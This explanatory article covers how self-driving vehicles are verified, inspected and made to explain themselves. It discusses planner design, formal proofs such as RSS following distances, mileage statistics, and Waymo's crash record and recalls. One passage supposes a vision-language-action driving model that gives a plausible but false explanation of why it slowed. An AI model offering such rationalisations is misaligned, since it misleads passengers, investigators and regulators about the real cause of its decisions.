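# Verification, transparency and self-explanation in autonomous vehicles

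## The parts of a self-driving vehicle and the three demands

A self-driving vehicle is a car, aircraft, spacecraft or train in which software does some or all of the work of a driver or pilot. For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation, from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the software can drive anywhere. Robotaxis that carry passengers without a human driver are at Level 4 because they can do so only within a limited area.

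Self-driving vehicles can kill people when they fail, so regulators, crash investigators, engineers and passengers want three things: proof that the system behaves correctly (verification), decisions that an outsider can inspect (transparency), and an account from the system itself of why it acted (self-explanation). Much of this demand comes from crashes. In their survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) observe that after a crash both consumers and regulators want to know whether a bad decision by the software caused it. Answering that question requires some understanding of the software's parts.

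### Perception, planner and controller

Most driving software has three main parts. Perception works out what is around the vehicle, the planner chooses what to do, and the controller carries out the choice by steering, accelerating and braking. Junctions are a useful example because they involve all three parts and because, according to *Safe Operations at Roadway Junctions*, about 36% of collisions happen at intersections.

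Suppose a car approaching a junction at 36 km/h is about to turn across the oncoming lane while a van comes the other way. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has published rules for this case.

Perception turns raw camera images and laser measurements into a short description of the scene. Autoware's *Planning component design* lists the planner's inputs: detected objects, the state of each traffic light, and a grid map that marks which areas are occupied or hidden from view. By this stage, the van is represented as an object with a position, a speed and a predicted path.

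The planner then finds a route on the map, chooses a behaviour (go or wait), and computes a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds that usually covers the next ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Deciding whether to go or wait is the hard part. Under the rules in Autoware's *Intersection*, the planner predicts when the van will first cross the car's path, adds a safety margin before and after that time, and checks whether the car would be on the same stretch of road during that window. If the van is four seconds away and both margins are two seconds, the window runs from second two to second six. If the check finds an overlap, the planner switches to "stop" at once. It switches back to "go" only after the check has stayed clear for a set period, which prevents it from rapidly switching back and forth. If a parked lorry hides part of the oncoming lane, the car stops at the line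 and then creeps forward until the view opens.

The car also has a point of no return, one stopping distance before the lane it has to cross. With an illustrative reaction delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 3) metres to stop, or about 22. Once the car passes that point with a verdict of "safe", the collision check ends, because braking then would leave the car standing in the van's way. The verdict therefore has to stay true for the next several seconds. Autoware's developers concede that a perfectly safe decision in advance is "almost impossible", because sensors have limited range and the van may speed up.

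The controller converts the finished trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, and corrects the car when it drifts off that path. Apart from a last-resort emergency brake, the controller does not respond to the van. If the car and the van collide, an investigator can therefore narrow the inquiry to whether perception missed the van, the planner misjudged the gap, or the brakes responded late.

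### Planners written as rules and planners learned from data

Autoware's junction code is a rule-based planner, with conditions that programmers wrote by hand. A learned planner is a neural network. Its developers adjust millions of numerical weights until the output resembles recorded human driving or scores well in simulation, and those weights contain no written rule such as "wait for the van".

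Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* credits hand-coded planners with robust performance in known situations, but they do badly in unfamiliar ones and in manoeuvres that drivers negotiate with each other, such as merging. A planner trained on data can learn how to merge and how driving in London differs from driving in Mumbai, but it can also pick up bad habits from drivers who ignore stop signs. If a single network covers everything from camera to trajectory, engineers struggle to establish what it has learned, which makes it hard to validate. Tesla accepted this drawback. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, said the old modular code was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

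Leading developers now mostly use learned planners. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo, with more than 200 million driverless miles, also uses learned networks, despite an outdated reputation for relying on handwritten rules. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts. One fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects. Another, a network that processes both images and language, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that is physically clear. The last generates the trajectory.

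Waymo has kept two parts of the older designs, a readable middle layer made of objects and road layout, and a separate onboard check on every trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the check compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks one. Engineers call such a component a runtime monitor. Waymo's monitor is itself "AI-based", so it must be validated too. Neither post compares the system's driving with and without the monitor. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo is urging on the industry would also favour Waymo.

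Rule-based planners still sometimes outperform learned ones. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) took UniAD, an end-to-end research model, kept its perception fixed, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best textbook planner completed the route. Look concludes that the planner, not perception, caused those 31 crashes, a diagnosis made possible by separating the two parts.

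However, the result is narrower than the title suggests. Seven of the textbook planners did worse than the learned one, the best gained nothing against cars that steered straight at it, and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Simulated traffic can also inflate the scores of rule-based planners. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), these planners lost points once the surrounding cars reacted more realistically.

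### Rules, specifications and proofs

A logical rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". The junction planner uses such rules to choose what the car does. Its central rule is roughly "if the car's path and the van's overlap in time, and the car can still stop, then stop".

A specification judges it. It is an exact statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do, and it leaves open how the system manages that. "Never enter on red" might become

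□(red → ¬entering)

where □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The gain over English is that a computer can settle whether a given sequence of events satisfies the formula.

A proof starts from stated assumptions and reaches a claim through steps that each follow from earlier ones by fixed laws of logic. Formal verification uses proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Unlike a road test, which samples some cases, a proof covers every case in the model, but no others. The two main methods are theorem proving, in which a person or a program constructs the proof and a computer checks each step, and model checking, in which a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach.

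A toy junction shows how the search works. The light is red or green, the oncoming lane is empty or occupied, and the car is approaching, stopped, committed or entering, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 states. The planner's rule is to commit if the light is green and the lane is empty. The model checker starts with the car approaching, follows every change the model permits, and tests the specification in each state it reaches. It finds a failure in which the car commits on green, the light changes, and the car enters on red. The engineer can use this sequence, called a counterexample, to locate the fault.

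It does not show her what to fix. She could add an amber phase to the model, long enough for a committed car to get in, or relax the specification for cars that can no longer stop. Either change might be right. Even if the repaired model passes, the proof won't cover cyclists, because the model doesn't include them.

### Three demands that come apart

A vehicle can meet one of the three demands and fail another. Verification in the strict sense is the proof just described. Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out how and why the system made a decision. Code that an engineer understands easily may be useless to a passenger. Self-explanation is an account of a decision that the system produces from its own record or reasoning.

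An emergency brake can be proved safe without being able to explain itself. For example, it might consist of a single inequality between speed and distance, and its makers might have proved that, on a dry road and with accurate sensors, it always stops the car short of a stationary obstacle. If it keeps no log and produces no messages, a passenger cannot learn from it why the car stopped.

Autoware is nearly the opposite. Its code is public, its junction rules come with written reasons, and while driving it publishes "planning factors", such as the position of the obstacle that is causing a stop, which is a modest form of self-explanation. But nobody has proved the system correct, and its documentation lists a guarantee of absolute safety as a non-goal.

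The third case is a system that gives fluent but wrong explanations of its decisions. Some learned driving systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and produce both a driving path and text. Autoware's developers say only that this text "aims to explain the reasoning". Suppose the text reads "slowing for the pedestrian at the kerb", but the car slowed because of the brake lights of the car in front. If the pedestrian were erased from the image, the car would slow just as before. The text is then a rationalisation, a plausible reason that did not produce the decision. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause, even if the decision was bad.

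### What, when and why

Fisher, Dennis and Webster brought the three demands together in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013). They argued that engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but often also need to know why autonomous software acts as it does, because it makes its own choices. A neural network can act on its own, but its reasons are usually opaque. They proposed instead to put the important choices into a rational agent, a decision-making program with explicit reasons that it should be able to give on request.

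The usual design is the BDI agent, named after its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong; desires are its long-term goals; intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Programmers write its plans as rules. In the paper's example, an agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food. It adopts the goal of going to the shop, then buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. If someone asks why it went to the shop, the answer is already stored as data.

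The system has three layers, with the agent at the top, continuous controls such as an autopilot in the middle, and the hardware at the bottom. In the junction example, the agent would decide whether to turn, pass that decision down, and act again only if something changed. Formal verification suits the agent, mathematical analysis and simulated tests suit the controls, and tests in real environments suit the hardware. Formal verification is feasible for the agent because it mostly receives yes-or-no signals, such as whether a gap has fallen below a threshold, rather than exact sensor values. A model checker can check every combination of these signals.

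Such a proof is deliberately limited. It shows that the agent never picks an option it believes will end badly, but not that its choices will turn out well. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit by arguing that no model of the real world is exact and by comparing the agent to a human pilot. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will act safely. Nobody can inspect a pilot's reasoning to check this, but one can inspect an agent's. The comparison is good for questions of blame but less reassuring at the junction, where an agent that never received information about the van would be blameless and still hit it. The paper treats the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a separate problem for other methods.

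Cars are only one application. The paper's worked examples include an unmanned aircraft that must follow the Rules of the Air and a satellite that can be pushed off its path by a leaking fuel line. Rail has used driverless vehicles for longer, and *Safe Operations at Roadway Junctions* takes its design principles for automated road vehicles from automated guideway transit, in which driverless vehicles run on their own track.

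It is hard to say how many real vehicles are built this way. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher had only anecdotal evidence from engineers that such designs were spreading. He wanted the agent kept as small as possible, since proof becomes harder as rules multiply (people disagree about whether a large rule set stays readable). He also pointed to a trend in robotics of adding a "monitor" or "governor" that assesses actions before the robot takes them, and suggested that one could view it as another agent making high-level decisions. Waymo's validation layer has this role in an otherwise learned system. Waymo's posts leave open whether the layer stores its reasons in a form that anyone could read.

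## Whether test miles can replace proof

Proof takes skilled work and covers only a model of the car, so a developer might ask why anyone needs it. The alternative is to drive the car a long way and count the crashes. The standard argument against relying on that has three premises:

1. Serious failures are rare.
2. Showing by driving that a failure is rare takes a great many miles.
3. The software and the roads change while the miles add up, so the early miles describe a car that no longer exists.

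If all three hold, test driving alone cannot give enough assurance about a vehicle that can kill people. The best-known version of this argument about cars dates from 2016, when Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo, which has since driven about 200 times as far, so the argument can now be compared with a real driving record.

### The 275-million-mile figure

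In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, or about one every 92 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, here 1.09 / 100,000,000. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. The fleet has to go far enough that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

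(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. That is the best case, because a single death during the count raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. It takes much longer to show that the fleet is better than human drivers, since the count then has to separate two small rates that lie close together. Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes differ enormously:

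| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The arithmetic is sound, but the table also suggests a way to reduce the miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. On that measure, about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

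Bishop's shortcut works only if a driverless car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's. That assumption may not hold, because software could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. Checking it requires data on severe crashes, which Waymo has now collected.

### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo publishes crash data on its Safety Impact page, using reports that federal rules require it to file. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, they had about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the human rate. Among collisions between vehicles, the percentage reduction was largest at intersections (15 crashes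 against an expected 404) and smallest in front-to-rear crashes (88 against 169).

Waymo did this analysis itself, and its choices could affect the result. It raised the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction is still about 74%. Robotaxis also drive empty some of the time, which means fewer people can be injured, but crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82%. In an outside study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although the rate in Austin was higher than for human drivers.

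Waymo has driven enough miles to show an improvement in injury rates. Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. Waymo has driven farther than that, and its improvement is about four times as large. The result applies only to the places where the cars drive, which analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out are urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways.

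The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation apply only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's total of 271.3 million is very close to that, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It reports a combined category, "serious injury or worse", in which its cars had 95% fewer crashes than the benchmark, or about 3 against 58. This is good evidence for Bishop's assumption, since the reduction was larger for severe crashes than for injury crashes in general. It also means there were at most about three fatal crashes, unless there were others for which Waymo could not obtain the police report.

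Waymo's death rate is very uncertain whether its cars have been in no fatal crashes or as many as three. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. If Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the national rate. With one fatal crash the limit is 1.75, and with three it is 2.86. These limits are rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, not crashes. They also include crashes that another driver caused. Still, they explain why Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. The large drop in severe crashes makes a high death rate unlikely, but severe crashes are only an indirect measure of deaths.

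The timing of the evidence also matters. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test drives could show that a car was safe before the public used it, whereas Waymo gathered its miles largely by carrying passengers, with a fleet that now has thousands of cars. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's April 2026 rules require, among other things, 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles. If a car drove all 50,000 miles without a crash, one could be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once every 16,700 miles or so, while human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles.

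Before each release, Waymo relies on a "safety case", a structured argument supported by test results. It later uses the crash record to check whether that argument was right, but does not claim that test miles can replace proof.

### School buses and a change of software

The third premise, that the software changes during the count, matters in practice, as what happened with school buses shows. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses, or began to, and then drove past them.

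Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August 2025, engineers left that feature unchanged but changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the feature moved the car out of the way, causing the violation.

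Millions of earlier miles had not revealed this problem, because the two parts had not interacted in this way. How much that weakens the record depends on whether one is counting injuries or deaths. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. At an illustrative four million miles a week, a fleet would cover about 36 million miles in nine weeks. At Waymo's rates, it would have about 24 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 136 for human drivers, which is more than enough to show a difference for that release alone. But 36 million miles is only about an eighth of the minimum needed to judge the death rate. Estimating that rate therefore requires pooling miles from many releases, as Waymo does, and assuming that the releases are similar enough to be counted together. They probably are for the most part, but the August release shows that a modest change can matter.

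Waymo's school bus violations would not have shown up in its crash record or injury count, because the company knew of 12 citations but no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

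Waymo's on-road monitoring caught the first known case of the fault on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had the fix by 17 November. But most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after that date, and in November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

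One of the later incidents had a quite different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from a preliminary report by federal crash investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, though the Waymo car was the first to stop.

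### Closed freeway lanes

On freeways, Waymo's cars drove into lanes closed for construction. Waymo identified at least 13 cases in April and May 2026, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. According to the regulator's account in American Bazaar (2026), the software either failed to detect the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). It began installing a fix on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026).

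In November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and the workers present in such zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the closure (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

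The 82% reduction and the freeway ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, so it doesn't estimate freeway risk. Even a freeway comparison could miss this danger, because a car can drive through a closure many times before a worker is in its path. California's regulator acted on the pattern without waiting for a crash, which seems right, so it did not treat crash counts as sufficient either.

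### Whether proof would have caught them

The original school-bus fault is the best case for proof. A specification for it is short:

□(stopped ∧ bus signals active → ¬move off)

where ∧ means "and". Suppose engineers model the decision with two yes-or-no inputs, whether the bus's signals are active and whether the car is blocking a priority vehicle. There are only four combinations. If clearing the way outranks staying put, the specification fails when both answers are yes. A model checker tries that combination whether or not the prediction software has ever produced it, so it could have exposed the fault before August 2025, while the fault was still dormant.

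But someone would have had to write that specification, and engineers would have to be able to model the ranking of the two behaviours. Waymo didn't disclose in its filing whether the ranking is a written rule or was learned by a network. If a network learned it, the four-row check can't be applied, and it is more practical to give the specification to a runtime monitor that stops the car from moving off.

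The January incident would probably have passed the same check. The car was relying on a remote assistant's report that the signals were off, and given that information, it was allowed to move off. Engineers could write a stricter rule that never lets a remote assistant override the car's own detection of a flashing light. But cars would then be stranded whenever their cameras wrongly detected one, which is presumably why they are designed to consult a person.

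For the closures, the answer depends on the cause. A missed sign is a failure of perception, and a proof about decisions would not catch it because the proof takes perception's output as given. If the software put avoiding another hazard first, a model checker could find the conflict between the two aims but could not decide which should take priority. Swerving into an empty closed lane to avoid a crash may be right. For the patrol cars, the difficulty is that a proof checks only the rules someone has written down, and driving on real roads is a good way to discover missing rules.

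Test miles fail to establish the death rate, but that alone is not enough to justify formal proof. Kalra and Paddock called for other methods alongside driving, such as simulation, scenario tests and mathematical modelling, and still expected some uncertainty to remain. A proof cannot supply a death rate either. Its advantage is that engineers can repeat it for every new release before any car carries a passenger, whereas the count of miles strictly has to start again.

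## What a proof about a moving vehicle establishes

The best-known guarantee about a moving car covers the basic task of not hitting the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it on behalf of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers, and they estimated that a fleet would need to drive some 30 billion miles to demonstrate it. As an alternative to driving those miles, they offered Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with mathematical proofs.

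RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash as long as other road users stay within stated limits. The car can still be hit, because a car with traffic on every side cannot get out of the way if another vehicle steers into it, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. The limits are numerical, and the guarantee depends heavily on their values.

### The safe following distance

When one car follows another in the same lane, the worst case is that the lead car brakes as hard as its limit allows, while the following car keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes with only the minimum force the rule requires.

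Let the rear car's speed be v and the lead car's u. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, accelerates at up to A in that time, and then brakes at b. The lead car brakes at up to B. While reacting, the rear car covers vρ + ½Aρ² and reaches a speed of v + Aρ. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed s travels s²/2b before it stops. The gap therefore has to be at least the rear car's total stopping distance minus the lead car's:

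d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision if b is smaller than B. Once the two cars are at the same speed, the lead car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

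Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 metres while reacting and another 84.5 while braking, and the lead car covers 39.1. The safe distance is about 58 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Own braking (m/s²) | Lead car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance |
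|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 58.2 m |
| 6 | 8 | 30.0 m |
| 4 | 10 | 66.0 m |
| 4 | unlimited | 97.3 m |

The proof is equally valid in every row. But suppose a developer assumes the car will brake at 6 m/s² and the car follows at 30 metres. If it brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the stationary lead car at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. If the car instead keeps the 58-metre gap but the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8 m/s², it hits the lead car at about 8 m/s.

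The braking rate chosen for the car itself also determines how much braking it has in reserve. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines this rate as the hardest comfortable braking, which is well below what tyres can do on a dry road. Raising the rate shortens the gap but leaves the car with less braking in reserve.

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the car ahead could stop instantly. This is the safest assumption, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally with the gaps it requires. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for ice or snow. That seems right, but it makes the theorem depend on a policy decision.

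A safe gap at one moment doesn't guarantee safety for a whole journey, so RSS adds a "proper response". When the gap falls below the safe distance, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof divides the journey into stretches. Each stretch starts from a safe gap, and the response brings the car to the next safe gap or to a standstill without a collision.

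### Proving it for continuous motion

The toy junction in the first section had 16 states, so a model checker could visit them all. Two cars in a lane have infinitely many states, because their positions and speeds vary continuously. A proof about the cars usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted action can make false.

*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) gives such a proof for cars that follow one another. It uses a form of differential dynamic logic, a language that combines program steps, such as "brake" or "accelerate", with differential equations for the car's motion between steps. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that the program α can reach.

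Their program is a loop. The lead car picks any acceleration between −B and A. The follower may always brake at b or harder, may stay put if it has stopped, and may choose freely only if it passes a distance test. Both cars then move for at most ε seconds before the follower gets to choose again, so ε has the same role as the reaction time in RSS. With x for the follower's position and y for the leader's, the main part of the invariant is

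x + v²/2b < y + u²/2B

The left side is the point where the follower would stop if it braked now, and the right side is the point where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as possible. If the follower's stopping point is always behind the leader's, the cars never collide.

To see why the loop preserves this, consider how fast the follower's stopping point moves. At acceleration a, its rate of change is v(1 + a/b). If the follower brakes at b or harder, that is zero or negative, so the stopping point does not advance. The leader can't brake harder than B, so its stopping point never moves back. Braking therefore keeps the invariant true. If the follower accelerates at A for ε seconds, its stopping point advances by

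(1 + A/b)(εv + ½Aε²)

and the distance test lets it accelerate only if there is more room than that between the two stopping points.

With the numbers used above, the invariant requires a gap of 39.1 metres and the distance test adds 19.1, for a total of 58.2 metres. This matches RSS exactly, because multiplying out the square in the RSS formula gives the condition that Loos and colleagues had published six years earlier.

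They checked the two-car proof with a theorem prover called KeYmaera, then extended the result to any number of cars in any number of lanes. Adding cars can create a conflict that the two-car proof doesn't cover. If two cars merge at once, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it, the car in the middle might have to slow down for one and speed up for the other. The model prevents this by letting a car enter a lane only where it will be safely behind the car ahead and safely ahead of the car behind.

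The result is very general about traffic, but it holds only under quite narrow physical conditions, in which every car obeys the rule, the lanes are straight, acceleration takes effect instantly, and each car receives accurate information about the car ahead within ε seconds. Loos and colleagues left curved lanes and inaccurate sensors to future work.

Later authors applied the same tools to RSS itself. Hasuo noted in 2022 that people had proved its rules by hand but not in a form that a computer could check, which leaves room for human error in complicated scenarios. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, then gave a machine-checked proof that the following distance is safe. They also proved that it is the shortest safe distance, because with any smaller starting gap, some permitted sequence of actions in the model ends in a collision. They did not prove the rules for sideways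 movement, which are harder to prove because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping.

Machine checking can also reveal design errors. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) models several versions of a controller for driving within a lane and reports that subtle changes to the decision logic created dangerous edge cases.

### Reaching a goal, and predicting where others can be

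A car that never sets off satisfies every rule considered so far. Suppose a car in the fast lane has to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. It must keep a safe distance from other road users, but it could do that indefinitely without reaching the shoulder.

Hasuo and colleagues dealt with this in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022). They extended a standard notation for proofs about programs, which states what must be true before and after the program runs. Their version has four parts:

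{P} α {Q} : S

In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a proof about a manoeuvre α establishes that if condition P is true when α begins, then α finishes, Q is true at the end, and S is true throughout. If the manoeuvre is pulling over, Q is "stopped at the target" and S is "at a safe distance from every other car".

Engineers split the manoeuvre into stages, such as two lane changes followed by a stop, and work backwards from the end. They find the conditions under which the final stop is certain to succeed, and make those the goal of the lane change before it. Engineers can join the stages because a proof of {P} α {Q} and a proof of {Q} β {R} together prove that α followed by β leads from P to R. Working back to the first stage gives them a test that the car can apply before it starts to pull over. Hasuo and colleagues found in experiments that the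 resulting rules achieved the goal and avoided collisions. The drawback is that each kind of driving situation needs its own rule and proof.

Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich and his colleagues have developed a different approach, which uses reachable sets. The software computes every position that another road user could occupy at each moment, and accepts a path only if it avoids all of them. If a van is moving at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², then after one second it will be somewhere in a five-metre stretch of road. After two seconds the stretch is almost 18 metres long.

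The sets grow so quickly that they would soon leave the car with nowhere to go, which limits how far ahead the method is useful. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the guarantee as covering the next one or two seconds. It also notes that Althoff's sets leave out behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for a crash. So this method, like RSS, relies on a judgement about what other people can reasonably be expected to do.

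An invariant has no time limit, but somebody has to find it, and it works best when the equations are simple. Reachable sets don't have to be found this way, because the software can compute them for the actual scene. The approaches can also be combined. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, cites work that applies predicted positions to RSS.

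### Where the proof stops

Proofs of this kind depend on assumptions that a real car can violate. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) identifies three. The software must already have a symbolic description of the scene, such as the positions of obstacles. The designer must have a complete model of what every road user might do. The equations of motion must be accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions.

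Their example is a car approaching a stop sign at position m. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

At 10 m/s, with the same acceleration, braking and reaction time as before, the car has to be at least 20.4 metres from the sign. The proof shows that a car with this controller never passes the sign's position, m. But no sensor provides m directly, so the perception software has to find the sign in an image and estimate its distance. If the estimate is five metres too long, the car can overrun the sign by five metres even though every step of the proof is correct.

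Engineers can allow for such an error by adding five metres to the margin, as long as they can put an upper limit on the error. Hasuo cites research that makes RSS rules tolerant of uncertain measurements in a similar way. But no margin helps if the camera misses the sign altogether, because the controller then has no value for m to put in the formula.

Even with perfect perception, the model of the world may be wrong. RSS assumes that the lead car does not roll backwards, and Loos and colleagues assume that brakes respond instantly. A more realistic model makes the proof harder. Strauss and Mitsch point out that adding tyre friction to their model would leave its equations without a neat solution.

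One proposal is to detect mismatches between the model and the real car while the car drives. A tool called ModelPlex turns the model used in the proof into a runtime monitor, which compares each observed change in speed and position with the changes that the model permits. In one simulation, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough for the proper response to prevent a crash. Without that response, the rear car hit the car in front.

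An alarm is less useful when the lead car breaks the assumptions, because the monitor can't lengthen the gap once that car has braked. In the earlier example, where the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car that follows at 58 metres and brakes at 4 m/s² will crash. It could still stop in time by braking at 6 m/s², which requires a gap of only 38 metres. Using a comfortable braking rate in the formula therefore gives some protection against errors in the model, and a developer who assumes hard braking in the formula loses that protection.

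The specification can also be wrong, and Fulton and colleagues' three assumptions do not cover this. Their stop-sign formula requires that the car never pass the sign, so a car that obeyed it would never cross the junction, and a car parked a kilometre away would satisfy it. The formula is a teaching example, but real specifications have subtler versions of the same problem. For example, Waymo's cars could have kept the distance RSS requires from everything around them while driving down a closed freeway lane.

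A computer can't determine whether a specification is the right one, because that means comparing a formula with what people want. Hasuo, for example, proves that the following-distance rule prevents collisions, but offers only an informal argument that the rule respects RSS's principles of responsible driving, because those principles are stated in ordinary language.

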